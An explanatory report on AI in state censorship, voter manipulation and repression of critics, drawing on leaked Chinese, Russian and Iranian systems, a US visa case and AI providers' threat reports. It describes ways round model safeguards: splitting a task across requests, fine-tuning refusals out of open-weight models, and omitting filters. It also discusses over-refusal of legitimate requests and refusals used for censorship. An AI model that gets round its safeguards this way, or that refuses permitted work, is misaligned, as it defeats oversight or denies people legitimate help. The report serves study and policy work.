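# AI in Censorship, Voter Manipulation and the Punishment of Dissent, and When a Machine Should Decline to Help

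## The three kinds of task, and who can decline them

Governments, political parties and companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to remove speech they dislike, to deceive voters, and to find and punish critics. These aims predate AI, and the sociologist Jennifer Earl pointed out in a 2022 interview with Scientific American that governments and private actors "had already been using lots of repressive tools" before social media arrived. AI mainly changes the labor involved. In *Automatic Authorities*, a philosophical account of power exercised through computers, Lazar (2024) notes that automated surveillance doesn't need the many workers and large sums of money that manual surveillance does. Workers can decline to help, so once a machine does their work, it becomes a practical question whether the machine, or the company that runs it, should sometimes decline, on what grounds, and what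 declining would achieve.

### Definitions

Censorship is the suppression of lawful expression by a state, or by a private body acting for a state or for its own political advantage. "Lawful" has to mean lawful under international human rights standards, since a government could otherwise escape the definition by banning the speech first. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, cite the familiar example of the Chinese chatbot that will not discuss the 1989 Tiananmen Square massacre. A platform that deletes fake investment offers also removes text in bulk, and may use the same software, but it is not censoring because fraud is not protected expression. Hate speech is harder to classify, and Ball and Hackemann concede that societies draw the line in different places. They call the shaping of a model "misuse" when it violates recognized human rights, or when it serves a few powerful actors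 at the expense of users who can neither see nor contest it. The second condition covers more than censorship, since a company that trained its chatbot to hide defects in its own products would meet it without any political motive.

Voter manipulation means influencing votes or turnout through deception, impersonation, intimidation or concealment of who is speaking. One example is a text message that carries the name of an election office and gives one party's supporters the wrong polling day. A campaign that attacks its opponent under its own name is not manipulating voters in this sense, even if a machine wrote the attack and the argument is poor. A coordinated campaign that hides who runs it is usually called an influence operation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines manipulation in its glossary as changing beliefs or behavior without the person's full awareness,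 which could cover a good deal of ordinary advertising. The definition used here is narrower and excludes open persuasion.

Lazar argues that the effect on any one voter can be tiny and still matter. Suppose a million voters are each equally likely to choose either of two candidates, and a hidden campaign raises each voter's chance of choosing candidate A from 50 to 50.2 percent. The expected result is then 502,000 votes to 498,000. Each voter has lost little independence, but candidate A is now almost certain to win.

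Punishment of dissent is harm done to people because of their peaceful opposition, from lost jobs and visas to arrest and violence. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six government and police systems, including Sfera, which Moscow introduced so that metro passengers could pay by showing their faces. According to reports collected in the paper, police also used Sfera to pick out and detain people who had taken part in protests. British police forces use face-recognition vans to look for suspects. Scanning a crowd for someone suspected of throwing a bottle at a person's head is ordinary policing of violence, but scanning the same crowd for people on a list of the organizers is punishment of dissent. Any test for separating legitimate from illegitimate requests therefore has to consider purpose and target as well as the technology.

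Earl, Maher and Pan, in *The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism*, use the wider term repression for anything that is meant to make activism harder or riskier, or that does so in fact. Their review covers local police, corporations and powerful individuals as well as authoritarian states. When a state pursues its critics abroad, the term is transnational repression. *Transnational Repression*, a brief from the UN human rights office (OHCHR), says that no official definition exists and describes acts by a state or its proxy to "deter, silence or punish" criticism from outside its territory. These acts include assassination and kidnapping, but also refusing to renew a passport, hacking a phone, abusing an Interpol notice, or depriving a relative at home of their livelihood.

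### The steps, and what AI does in each

Each task breaks down into roughly the same steps, though few operations need all of them.

| Step | Censorship | Voter manipulation | Punishment of dissent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting | Copy posts as people publish them | Gather voter records and local grievances | Gather protest footage, posts, travel and payment data |
| Classifying | Mark posts by topic or attitude | Sort voters by opinion and likelihood of voting | Mark posts or meetings as hostile |
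| Identifying | Link several accounts to one author | Match voters to phone numbers | Put a name to a face or a pseudonym |
| Ranking | Put widely shared posts first | Pick voters whom a false message might move | Score people by supposed threat |
| Writing | Draft official replies, flood a topic | Draft fake notices, articles and personas | Draft threats, smears and case files |
| Acting | Delete, hide or block | Send messages through false accounts | Arrest, dismiss, refuse a visa, harass |

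The natural tool for classifying is a text classifier, a program that sorts writing into categories. Developers train it on examples that people have labeled. It then gives each new post a score for each category, and the operator sets how high a score must be to trigger action. *Automating Repression Beyond Borders* (Harrison and Wisniak, 2026) describes an Egyptian system that scanned Facebook, WhatsApp and other services for 26 topics, including calls for illegal demonstrations.

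At this scale, even small error rates affect many people. Suppose a million posts contain 1,000 calls to protest, and a classifier catches 90 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the rest. It flags 900 real calls and 9,990 other posts, so about eleven in every twelve flagged posts contain no call to protest. A censor may not mind these errors, but they matter to the people wrongly flagged, particularly if the police then visit them.

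To identify people, face recognition software converts a picture of a face into a long list of numbers, such that two pictures of the same person give similar lists. It then compares a stranger's list with those of people already on record and returns the closest matches, so its power depends heavily on the records it can search. Sania and colleagues report that Sfera draws on passport and public-service databases. One photograph of an exile at a demonstration abroad, matched against a database in their home country, could end years of anonymity.

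Ranking people may need less AI than one would expect. Harrison and Wisniak describe systems that calculate "risk scores" from people's contacts, speech and even shopping habits. The Integrated Joint Operations Platform, a police system in Xinjiang, uses advanced computer vision, but according to the investigations that Sania and colleagues cite, simple fixed rules determine whom the police detain.

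A large language model, or model, is an AI system trained on text to write, classify and code on request. Writing is the obvious use, and the test requests in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) included voter-suppression content, fabricated news articles and networks of automated accounts. A model also makes classifying easier, because an official no longer needs thousands of labeled examples. The official may only need to tell the model to mark every post that mocks the governor, and the same model can write the program that collects the posts.

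An AI agent is a model with access to tools, such as a web browser or a file system, that pursues a goal over many steps with little supervision. An agent can collect, classify, rank and write in a single run, where an employee used to carry the output of one program to the next. It can also take some of the final actions itself, by posting, messaging or suspending an account, though an arrest still requires a person. Harrison and Wisniak write that agents could continuously watch whole diaspora communities and rank their members for harassment or detention, while the government blames a rogue tool.

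People can't easily rely on machines to refuse these tasks, because most of the steps, on their own, are ordinary office work. A program that gathers public posts about a strike is as useful to a labor historian as to a secret police force. Users can also deliberately split a task so that no single request reveals it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists this technique among the known ways around a model's safeguards.

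### Where someone can withhold help

A model's trained refusal is the point closest to the request at which a task can be declined. Refusal here means that the model openly declines all or part of the task. It works at any hour and for every user at once, but the model has only the conversation to go on, and users may lie about who they are.

The provider, the company that develops the model or offers access to it, can add controls around the model without retraining it, such as hidden standing instructions and filters. The filters, usually separate classifiers, block requests or answers. The provider can install or remove these controls quickly. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who saw the Chinese model Yi-large produce an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal, presumably because a filter had caught the text.

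The provider can also ban an account or forbid a use by contract. It has better evidence than a single conversation offers, because a month of requests can reveal a pattern that no one request shows. But the provider must be able to see the use. Flock Safety, an American company whose license-plate cameras serve police and neighborhood associations, cannot detect abuse by its users, according to Sania and colleagues.

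An engineer can also decline to connect the metro's payment cameras to a police database, and usually knows who the client is. An official can decline to sign the order or act on the list. Amsterdam's officials shut down SlimmeCheck, a system for detecting welfare fraud, after a series of bias audits. The case did not involve political repression, but it shows that people inside an administration can stop a system even when its software works. Sania and colleagues conclude that developers, administrators and users all make choices that enable repression, so no single group is solely responsible.

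Refusal can serve a censor as well as obstruct one. A chatbot that will not discuss Tiananmen, for example, is technically refusing. Lazar observes that when a model refuses, its provider takes an option away from the user, and in doing so governs the user. Ball and Hackemann go further and argue that the technique that stops a model from giving bomb-making instructions can equally stop it from giving historical facts.

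### How a model comes to refuse

Pre-training, in which a model acquires language and general knowledge from enormous quantities of text, gives it no particular tendency to refuse. Refusals come mainly from the next stage, post-training. Developers first show the model harmful requests paired with answers that decline them, and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, until it produces similar answers. Then, as El Touny (2026) explains in *Silenced by Design*, human reviewers or other models compare two answers to the same request, and developers adjust the model toward the preferred kind. In some versions, written principles guide the comparison, and these can come from the rules that providers publish for their models.

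Whoever chooses the examples therefore decides what the model refuses. China's internet regulator reportedly requires providers to keep a set of 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline. Ball and Hackemann write that about half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party.

The model does not learn the reason for a refusal as precisely as a person might. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) traces over-refusal, in which a model declines legitimate requests that resemble forbidden ones, to harmless wording in the training examples. If harmful requests about crowds often contain the word "protest", the word can become a cue, and a student asking about the history of protest may get a refusal. El Touny reports that Microsoft's Copilot declined to summarize published work on AI in the Gaza war, while three other chatbots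 complied. This may be a case of over-refusal, but Copilot mentioned "blocked content", so the cause may have been a filter rather than training, and users can seldom tell which.

Models also have no single internal mechanism for refusal that developers could perfect. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained three models to refuse by three different methods and found that the method changed how the model computed a refusal. No method spread refusals across many components, preserved general ability, and kept refusals correctable through small edits all at once.

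### Open-weight models

All of this assumes that the provider keeps the model on its own computers. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, then run and alter it without the developer's oversight. A user can remove the model's refusals by training it further on examples in which it answers the requests it was trained to refuse. The provider's filters are even easier to defeat, since a user who runs the model independently can leave them out.

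Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) stress in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot recall a published one, see what people do with it, or stop them from sharing altered copies. Running and retraining the largest models still takes expensive computers and skilled staff, so Tse and colleagues expect this misuse to concentrate among well-resourced actors. Many governments have those resources, so these requirements offer limited protection here.

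Developers can make removal harder by deleting dangerous material before pre-training, so that the model never learns it. This works better for virology than for politics, because a model that can sort complaints by topic can also sort criticism of a president, and no one can delete that skill without ruining the model for everyone else.

Openness also has benefits. Researchers can inspect the weights for bias, speakers of neglected languages can adapt a model to their needs, and journalists can analyze sensitive files without sending them to a company. Users can also remove refusals that a censor added, though the same access lets them remove safeguards against repression.

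### What the different kinds of evidence can answer

Leaked files, procurement notices and investigations can establish that a particular agency used a particular system, and sometimes against whom. Because they cover only exposed cases, they are a poor guide to how common the practice is. Sania and colleagues found the least public information on how developers had designed and tested the systems. Harrison and Wisniak add that outsiders often cannot tell whether AI or only ordinary software was involved.

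AI companies' own records show what people asked a given company's models to do. They can reveal attempts that no journalist would come across, but the company decides what to publish, and it has no records from open-weight copies running elsewhere. Measuring effects across many cities or chatbots requires statistical studies, which can show that surveillance and protest are correlated more easily than they can show why. Experiments are better at identifying causes. Researchers can randomly assign people to read an AI-written message and measure whether their opinions shift, though a shift in survey answers may not change how people vote.

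Research on people who disobeyed orders, or failed to, is relevant to what a state gains by replacing them with machines. Whether a machine *ought* to refuse is a moral question, and what a provider must or may do is a legal one.

Finally, researchers can put requests to models and record the answers. These tests measure how models respond to requests but not how often people make them, and the results depend heavily on how the researchers classify the answers. In *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant*, one answer opened by declining to help suppress dissidents, then described how surveillance systems would identify protest organizers. This counts as compliance if the term means giving help that advances the user's request, with or without a warning. In the reverse case, an answer looks helpful but withholds the core of what the user wanted. The instructions to human raters in *Refuse without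 Refusal* (2026) class such an answer as a refusal. It would not be a refusal under a definition that requires the model to decline openly, because the user does not know that they have received no help.

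## Leaked files, procurement records and investigations of state systems

China has the richest public record of these systems because researchers can read its government tenders, company sales pages and job advertisements, and administrators sometimes leave servers unprotected. *The party's AI* (Ryan, Allen and colleagues, 2025) draws on such documents. It was produced for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that advises the Australian government, and funded by the Human Rights Foundation, which campaigns against authoritarian governments.

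### A Chinese censorship pipeline

Chinese law makes online platforms responsible for what their users post. Even small companies therefore need a way to censor posts, and the largest companies sell them one. Baidu, best known for its search engine, offers two products that together cover the whole censorship process. Ryan and colleagues reconstruct this process largely from Baidu's own descriptions.

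When a user uploads a post, picture or video, Baidu's Content Censoring Platform runs it through language and vision models before it spreads. The models estimate how likely the item is to break a rule. Depending on that probability, the platform blocks it, slows its spread or queues it for a person to check. Flagged items do not appear in feeds or search results.

The second product, the Human–Machine Review Platform, divides the queue into high-risk and standard items. Employees then judge satire, coded speech and anything else whose meaning depends on context. The platform logs each decision with the rule behind it, and engineers use the decisions to retrain the models. Users who repeatedly break the rules accumulate risk scores, which trigger harsher penalties. A dashboard alerts the client when discussion of a sensitive topic suddenly increases.

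Baidu reports that it has cooperated with public security agencies in more than 100 criminal cases, but its tools for this focus on fraud and cybercrime. Flagged posts can therefore reach the police, though the figure is not evidence that police have used them against dissidents. The platform's categories also include pornography and abusive advertising, much of which any large website would remove. Political material presumably falls under "prohibited content", since Chinese regulations require providers to act against anything that "subverts state power".

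Chinese censorship still depends on many people's cooperation. Job advertisements are a useful check on companies' sales pages, which describe products at their best. In a sample of 100 advertisements from 2025, companies were still looking for human reviewers, and some asked for "political acumen". The most common salary was 3,000 to 6,000 yuan a month (about $420 to $840). Companies also expected reviewers to report new slang and the software's mistakes so that engineers could improve it. Ryan and colleagues cite Open Technology Fund research that found more than 3,000 staffing firms supplying censorship workers in 2025. The Insider's *AI in an iron grip*, a survey of several dictatorships that gives few sources, claims that AI has removed the need for large numbers of moderators, which is hard to reconcile with that finding.

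Commercial models, including DeepSeek's, handle Uyghur, Tibetan and Mongolian poorly because too few customers need these languages. The Chinese state is therefore funding a laboratory at Minzu University in Beijing to build models for them. The laboratory's website describes a planned "public-opinion prevention and control platform" that would cover minority regions and countries along the Belt and Road, China's overseas investment program. Many Uyghur speakers live in those countries, so the platform could also help the state repress Uyghurs abroad. The website is good evidence of the laboratory's aim, but it doesn't show that the platform works.

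### The leaked classification data

A leak reported in March 2025 shows the classifying step in more detail. Marc Hofer, who writes the newsletter NetAskari, found hundreds of gigabytes of data on an unsecured server linked to Baidu. Global Voices' *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) puts the total at 300 gigabytes and 133,000 items. According to China Media Project (2025), a research group that studied a small part of the data, each article came with the same instruction for a language model to act as a "meticulous and serious data annotator for public sentiment management" and put the article into one of 38 categories. The model returns its answer in a standard format that other programs can read.

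Most of the categories, such as culture and sports, would suit any news archive. Three are labeled "highest priority": military information, social developments and current affairs. Taiwan's political situation is the only specific example the instruction gives for any category. The articles, mostly from 2024, included advice for families whose relatives Shanghai police had detained without charge, and a report on a doctor imprisoned for fraudulent diagnoses.

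The instruction tells the model to sort articles for "public opinion monitoring" and does not tell it to delete anything, so the many reports that call this a dataset for censorship go a step beyond the evidence. In China, that phrase refers to an industry whose clients include companies worried about their brands, although local governments made up 57 percent of its clients in 2013. Officials who monitor opinion often go on to suppress it, so the data may well be used for censorship. China Media Project could not confirm that Baidu had created the dataset or establish whether a regulator had ordered the categories.

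The leak also shows how little information a model may have when it decides whether to refuse. When the researchers gave Baidu's chatbot, Ernie Bot, the instruction and an article, it returned a category. A model built in another country might well do the same, since only the phrase about managing public sentiment hints at a political purpose.

### Prosecutors who must explain leniency

Ryan and colleagues also examine AI in the Chinese courts. Their most detailed example is the 206 System, which the speech-recognition company iFlyTek developed and Shanghai launched in 2019. It combines data from police, prosecutors and courts, and advises on whether to arrest, detain or release a suspect. Two academics with inside access found that its assessments used more than 50 variables, including the suspect's occupation, assets and credit history. Prosecutors told defendants the final recommendation,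 but did not fully disclose the data, the model or its accuracy.

Shanghai's prosecutors began training language models on more than 200,000 legal documents in 2023, and added DeepSeek in March 2025. Their case-handling system recommends sentences and checks prosecutors' decisions. If the model recommends prosecution and a prosecutor wants to drop the case, or it recommends prison and the prosecutor prefers probation, the prosecutor has to explain why and submit a form for approval. Prosecutors can still be more lenient than the model recommends, but doing so now takes extra paperwork and draws a superior's attention. Police in Xinjiang had even less discretion. They were ordered to follow the Integrated Joint Operations Platform without question, although early versions wrongly classified some people as high risk.

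The evidence about courts mostly concerns ordinary crime. A similar system in Anhui Province handles theft, injury and traffic cases. Ryan and colleagues infer the danger to dissidents from the Communist Party's control over police, prosecutors and judges. The inference is unproven but reasonable, since Chinese courts acquitted only 418 people in 2024.

### The Zhangjiakou dashboard

Hofer later came across a police system for tracking foreigners in Zhangjiakou, a ski region near Beijing that hosted events at the 2022 Winter Olympics. In *Sharp Eyes*, published under the name NetAskari, Hofer describes a website that anyone could reach, with a login screen and a menu of prepared lists. The lists covered fugitives, international students, "key personnel" (a police euphemism for people under active surveillance) and journalists. The list of journalists contained almost every foreign correspondent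 based in Beijing around 2021, with passport numbers, private phone numbers and official visa photographs. *New Chinese surveillance leaves foreigners nowhere to hide* (Zheng, 2026), a report for the German broadcaster DW, says Hofer was also on that list.

For each person, the design combines sightings from street cameras with face recognition, carriage and seat numbers from railway records, and records of hotel and hospital visits. Face-recognition gates at the ski lifts add photographs, some of which matched journalists on the list. The software uses repeated sightings of the same people together to map who knows whom. Police can mark a person as "trackable" and follow that person's movements on a map. The map of contacts may be the most dangerous part for a reporter's sources, because police could find and intimidate them without following the reporter.

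The dashboard is strong evidence of what police wanted and what data they held, but weak evidence that they had already used it to stop anyone's reporting. NetAskari, who found the website, stresses that it was a demonstration with no live data. Much of the personal information was real, though, and the visa photographs suggest that whoever built the site had access to government records. Every person had the same "risk level" of 63 percent, which looks like a placeholder, and the report generator was unfinished. Zheng writes as though the system were already following people, which is a stronger claim than NetAskari makes. The Human Rights Foundation, summarizing a *New York Times* investigation, reports nearly 12,000 entries and notes that nobody outside knows how police have used them.

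### Iran's enforcement of veiling

Iranian law requires women to cover their hair in public. Many go uncovered as an open act of opposition, so enforcing the law also punishes dissent. In its *Report of the independent international fact-finding mission* (2025), the UN Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which has a mandate from the Human Rights Council, documents several ways the authorities look for these women.

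Nazer is a phone app from the Iranian police. Officials vet its users, who can report an uncovered woman in a car by entering the place, date, time and license plate, according to an account of the mission's findings carried by AccessWDUN. Police use the plate to find the vehicle's owner, and the mission found that the authorities were still confiscating women's vehicles over alleged violations. An update in September 2024 extended the app to ambulances, taxis and public transport, according to the news report *Iran turns to tech to crush dissent*. The investigators obtained the app, so there is little doubt about its functions.

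But Nazer, as described, needs little AI, because its users do the recognizing and the software passes on their reports. The evidence of face recognition is clearer at Tehran's Amirkabir University, where the authorities installed it at the entrance gate to find women without a headscarf. The mission also reported drones watching women in public places, and cameras on major roads that it believed were used in the search. The Insider describes algorithms that identify women, issue fines and block bank accounts without direct police involvement, but it names no source for this. The UN evidence better fits a program that relies on volunteers to inform on strangers than a fully automatic one. Many ordinary Iranians could decline to take part in such a program.

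The free-speech organization ARTICLE 19 traced much of Iran's surveillance and censorship equipment to Chinese companies, according to *HRF's AI for Individual Rights Newsletter #7* (Human Rights Foundation, 2026). Since 2010, Chinese exports have helped the government expand internet monitoring, content filtering and face recognition. They also contributed to the near-total internet shutdown of January 2026, during a violent crackdown on protests. Supply records of this kind identify companies that could have declined to sell, but they seldom show which equipment led to a particular arrest.

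The same newsletter reports a more recent use of AI against Iranian critics. The cybersecurity firm HarfangLab found that hackers linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guards had used AI to build a campaign against people documenting the killings of January 2026. The hackers disguised malware as lists of the dead, so that people searching for missing relatives or friends might open it.

### Russia's censor and its cameras

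The evidence from Russia includes both leaked plans and the names of people police arrested. In November 2022 the Cyberpartisans, a group of Belarusian hackers, announced that they had broken into a center that works for Roskomnadzor, Russia's internet censor. IStories' *Inside the Censorship Machine* (2023) draws on more than two million of the stolen documents and images. Roskomnadzor's staff had been searching for forbidden material largely by hand, using keyword programs whose results someone had to check, and they could not keep up.

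The planned replacement begins with a crawler, which automatically copies text, sound, pictures and video from the web. A central module then analyzes everything with neural networks, programs that learn from examples. One part, MIR, would find forbidden text and trace its source. Another, Oculus, would check 200,000 images a day for calls to demonstrate and comparisons of the president to Hitler or a werewolf. A third, Vepr, would predict which stories might cause unrest and warn the security agencies. The documents list 101 topics to watch. Some, such as child pornography, are unrelated to dissent, but others include "Criticism of Russian healthcare" and the opposition leader Alexei Navalny's entire network of supporters.

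Test results in an internal presentation put the module's accuracy for January 2022 at 79 percent for child pornography and 72 percent for drugs, but only 14 percent for material about the Islamic State and 20 percent for material about Right Sector, a Ukrainian nationalist group. The older keyword lists scored 27 and 30 percent on those last two subjects, but on social networks rather than search results, so the comparison is rough. IStories found no sign that the module could yet recognize insults to the president. These figures predate modern language models, which are much better at interpreting context. Roskomnadzor has since planned a 2.27 billion ruble ($29 million) AI filtering system. Technical experts cited by The Insider doubt that its equipment could run complex models on live internet traffic, but it could analyze stored traffic and add sites to a blocking list later.

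The correspondence also shows that Roskomnadzor had trouble finding people to build its tools. In October 2020 one employee suggested asking several neural-network experts for unpaid help. A colleague expected them to refuse rudely, because the agency was offering no money or interesting technology and programmers had a poor opinion of it. Another proposed offering them contacts with powerful people and "our friendship". The agency later commissioned research from the Moscow Institute of Physics and Technology and hired a contractor for Oculus, so these difficulties may have slowed the project but did not stop it.

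The evidence on face recognition is firmer because it includes individual cases. *Kremlin Leaks* (Carlson, Laine and colleagues, 2024) describes the case of Vladimir Zalishchak, then a local politician in Moscow, who attended a large demonstration for Navalny in January 2021. Minivans with cameras filmed the crowd, and police did not intervene. A week later, a camera in the metro recognized Zalishchak, and police arrested him on the train. Officers said he was on the face-recognition system's wanted list. A court sentenced him to 15 days in prison for taking part in an illegal gathering, and the court documents refer to the camera footage.

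Other records suggest that there were similar cases. Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 court cases and found that cameras had played an important role in the arrests of hundreds of protesters. OVD-Info, a Russian group that tracks political arrests, counted at least 141 people whom police detained in the Moscow metro in 2022 after cameras recognized them. They had done nothing illegal that day but had protested in the past. The group found another 19 cases after Navalny's funeral in March 2024. These figures are probably too low, since police often cite secrecy and omit face recognition from the file.

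Leaked budgets in the same investigation show that the presidential administration set aside at least 11.2 billion rubles, over €111 million, for a video-analysis platform between 2024 and 2026. One budget line gives its purpose as checking individuals for "destructive and/or disloyal behavior". Yet by May 2026 only about 7 percent of Russia's 15 million cameras, or about a million, were connected to AI, according to The Insider.

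Much of the recognition software comes from NtechLab, a company that began with an app for identifying strangers users might want to date. The European Union imposed sanctions on it in 2023 for supporting human rights violations. Its founders say they signed an anti-war petition and gave up their shares. By then the software was already in use, and the company carried on without them. As their departure shows, engineers who refuse further work can't take back a finished product that someone else owns.

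### The American visa revocations

In March 2025 Axios reported that the US State Department was starting a program called "Catch and Revoke", which would use AI to help review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders. Officials told Axios that the program aimed to find foreigners who appeared to support Hamas or other designated terrorist groups and cancel their visas. Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the revocations by saying that the government had admitted these people to study, not to disrupt campuses. In some cases the administration also relied on a law that lets it deport a noncitizen whose presence the secretary believes would harm American foreign policy.

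The American Association of University Professors and the Middle East Studies Association sued, and the case, *AAUP v. Rubio*, went to trial in a federal court in Boston in July 2025. The government denied having a policy of deporting people for their opinions. On September 30, 2025, Judge William Young ruled that officials had violated the First Amendment by targeting noncitizens for pro-Palestinian speech in order to frighten others into silence. He also held that noncitizens lawfully in the country have the same free-speech rights as citizens. Because this is a trial court's ruling, it does not bind other courts.

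The trial established much less about AI. A Homeland Security official testified that analysts wrote reports on student protesters, and that many of the names came from Canary Mission, a website whose anonymous operators publish profiles of people they accuse of hatred toward Israel or Jews. This testimony suggests that people did much of the selecting. The court's finding that the government punished protected speech does not depend on whether software helped choose the targets, so it does not prove that software did.

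### Grading the documents

A tender or a budget shows what an agency wants. ChinaFile's *State of Surveillance* (2020) examined some 76,000 procurement notices and related documents, and found that officials across China were buying surveillance equipment, but that it was only partly coordinated and its effectiveness was uncertain. A signed contract is somewhat stronger evidence because the agency has committed money, though the supplier may still not deliver. In 2025, for example, police in Shanghai's Putuo district awarded a $200,000 contract for a "Holistic Personnel Archive System", according to Zheng.

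A detailed plan does not prove that a system works, as a recent Russian case shows. IStories' *AI at the (Federal Security) Service* (2026) describes Pauk ("spider"), an AI assistant for the branch of the FSB, Russia's security service, that suppresses the opposition. Pauk was meant to collect news, alert officers to events such as a demonstration near an embassy, and answer questions from the FSB's own records. A query about a "person of interest" might have returned a phone number and license plate. The leaked files include contract documents and tests on real FSB news digests, and the journalists also found the screen designs openly available online. Few investigations obtain this much evidence, but the contractor suspended the project in autumn 2025 after about a year and a half. A source familiar with the work told IStories that the company could not deliver it.

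Pauk was to run on Llama 2 from Meta, a company that Russia has designated as extremist. Because the model is open-weight, Meta could not have cut off access by closing an account. A shortage of skilled engineers stopped the project, but such shortages are likely to matter less as models get better at writing software.

A leaked file is evidence of what a system can do only when it records results, such as Roskomnadzor's accuracy figures. Work logs are better evidence because employees write them while running a system. The Washington Times (2025) reported that more than 7,000 lines of logs and code had leaked from TopSec, a Chinese cybersecurity company, and that analysts at the American firm SentinelOne concluded the company was "likely" helping to censor the internet. The word "likely" is appropriate because even a log may not record what happened to the person whose post disappeared.

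Court records can supply that person's name, as they did for Zalishchak. They are the strongest of these documents, but they cover only people the state charged, and are useful here only when the file mentions the technology. A student who loses a visa or a blogger whose posts nobody sees may never appear in one. The strongest cases also involve face recognition, which is older than the language models that people now ask to refuse such work. The leaked instructions, sales pages and tenders show that Chinese agencies and companies are using language models for monitoring and prosecution, but these documents do not connect a model's answer to the arrest of a named critic.

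## What AI companies found in their own users' activity

Leaked files seldom record what an official typed into a model, but the model's provider usually has the text on its servers. OpenAI, which runs ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which runs the Claude models, search their records for abuse, ban the accounts they find and publish some of the cases in threat reports. These reports are better evidence than any tender or budget of what a model did when someone asked it to help silence a critic.

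### How investigators find an operation

Investigators look at an account's habits over time and compare it with other accounts. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who drafted emails as employees of a Hong Kong consultancy. They typed in the simplified characters used in mainland China, although people in Hong Kong typically use traditional ones, and they mostly worked mainland business hours. They also connected through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. Using a VPN is weak evidence on its own, because OpenAI doesn't allow access from China, so anyone there has to hide their location.

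Investigators then search the public internet for text that the model produced. One user linked to Rybar, a Russian propaganda network, generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X under six different accounts. Investigators also use other companies' findings. In 2023 Meta attributed Spamouflage, a network of fake accounts, to people associated with Chinese law enforcement. When a ChatGPT user's prompts later pointed to a Spamouflage website, OpenAI already had a good idea who was behind it. Two OpenAI investigators said at a company event that they also use AI agents to look for suspicious patterns.

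An AI provider can sometimes catch a campaign before anyone else can. Social media companies see posts only once they circulate, while Anthropic may see the operation being built, as the company pointed out in a news story carried by WDBO. But the provider cannot track a text once the user copies it elsewhere, and it cannot see private messages, a police visit or the same user's requests to models it doesn't host.

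### The campaign against Sanae Takaichi

The most detailed case in OpenAI's February 2026 report concerns an account linked to a person associated with Chinese law enforcement. In mid-October 2025 the user asked ChatGPT to help plan an operation to discredit Sanae Takaichi, who became Japan's prime minister soon afterwards. Takaichi had publicly criticized human rights conditions in Inner Mongolia, a region of China.

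The user's plan called for operators to post and amplify negative comments about Takaichi, and to pose as foreign residents and email Japanese politicians complaints about her stance on immigration. They would use fake accounts and local internet users to stir up anger over the cost of living, accuse her of far-right leanings, and direct resentment at American tariffs. They would also spread praise of conditions in Inner Mongolia.

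ChatGPT refused to advise on the plan. At the end of October, the same user returned and asked ChatGPT to polish a status report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. The report covered five of the six parts and left out Inner Mongolia, the subject that had started the dispute.

Because the status report named hashtags, OpenAI could check whether the campaign existed. From late October, small numbers of posts with a hashtag meaning "right-wing symbiont" appeared on X, Blogspot and the Japanese art site Pixiv, alongside memes about American tariffs and Takaichi's supposed far-right links. Hardly anyone saw them. The most popular meme on Pixiv had 108 views, the tweets typically drew no response, and by late November none of the YouTube videos had more than four views. By the user's count, platforms had removed almost 200 of the operation's accounts in the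 first few days, so OpenAI probably found only part of the campaign.

The campaign went ahead despite ChatGPT's refusal, and it's hard to tell whether the refusal weakened it. The user already had a six-part plan, which ChatGPT would only have improved. The first hashtag was in awkward Japanese, and a more idiomatic version appeared in November. The operators may have lacked a good translator at first, but if so, they solved the problem within weeks. One Pixiv account labeled four of its five cartoons as AI-generated, and OpenAI's models do not appear to have made them, so the operators probably had other AI tools.

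### What the status reports revealed

The same user had ChatGPT edit regular reports on a much larger program that the user called "cyber special operations". According to one draft, the user's province alone had 300 operators, and other drafts mentioned similar teams elsewhere. OpenAI concluded that the program had at least hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts, and AI models that the teams ran on their own computers. A monthly report named DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen2.5, two Chinese open-weight language models, and YOLOv8, which recognizes objects in pictures. OpenAI could not confirm that the teams had used them.

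Much of this work punished dissent, and some of it was transnational repression. The user described spreading a fake obituary and pictures of a gravestone for Jie Lijian, a living dissident. Voice of America's Chinese service had reported a wave of such posts in 2023, which makes the claim credible. The user also described provoking the government critic Hui Bo into arguments on X and then filing thousands of complaints about the replies. OpenAI found that X had restricted Hui's account but could not establish why.

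Other claimed actions left no public trace. Operators had supposedly posed as US immigration officials and warned a dissident that their public statements broke the law. They had also supposedly forged US county court documents to try to get a social media platform to remove an account. Inside China, officers might make false accusations to a suspect's employer or landlord. In one update, the user's unit counted more than 50,000 posts on over 200 Western platforms, but fewer than 150 of those posts had drawn more than 300 shares or comments. The reports also included claims that some dissidents had lost followers, posted less or given up, and a message can frighten someone into silence even if nobody else reads it.

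OpenAI therefore learned most of what it knows about the program because ChatGPT did clerical work for the user. OpenAI would have received the first report even if the model had refused to edit it, because the user had already pasted it in. But after a refusal, the user might have taken the later reports elsewhere. This complicates the case for having models refuse every request connected with repression, although it is a poor reason to help with the repression itself.

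### Small requests that exposed larger systems

A year earlier, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) had described a similar case, "Peer Review", in which users who appeared to be in China asked ChatGPT to write sales pitches and debug code for a social media monitoring tool they called the Qianyue Overseas Public Opinion AI Assistant. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Finds Evidence AI-Powered Surveillance Tools Using ChatGPT*, the users claimed to have used the tool to send Chinese security services real-time reports on protests in the West.

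OpenAI saw no evidence that the Chinese surveillance tool ran on its models. According to Nover's *OpenAI digs up a Chinese surveillance tool*, it was built on Llama, Meta's open-weight model. OpenAI noticed the tool only because its developers wanted help with their code. Banning them ended the help they got with coding and writing copy, but could not shut down the tool.

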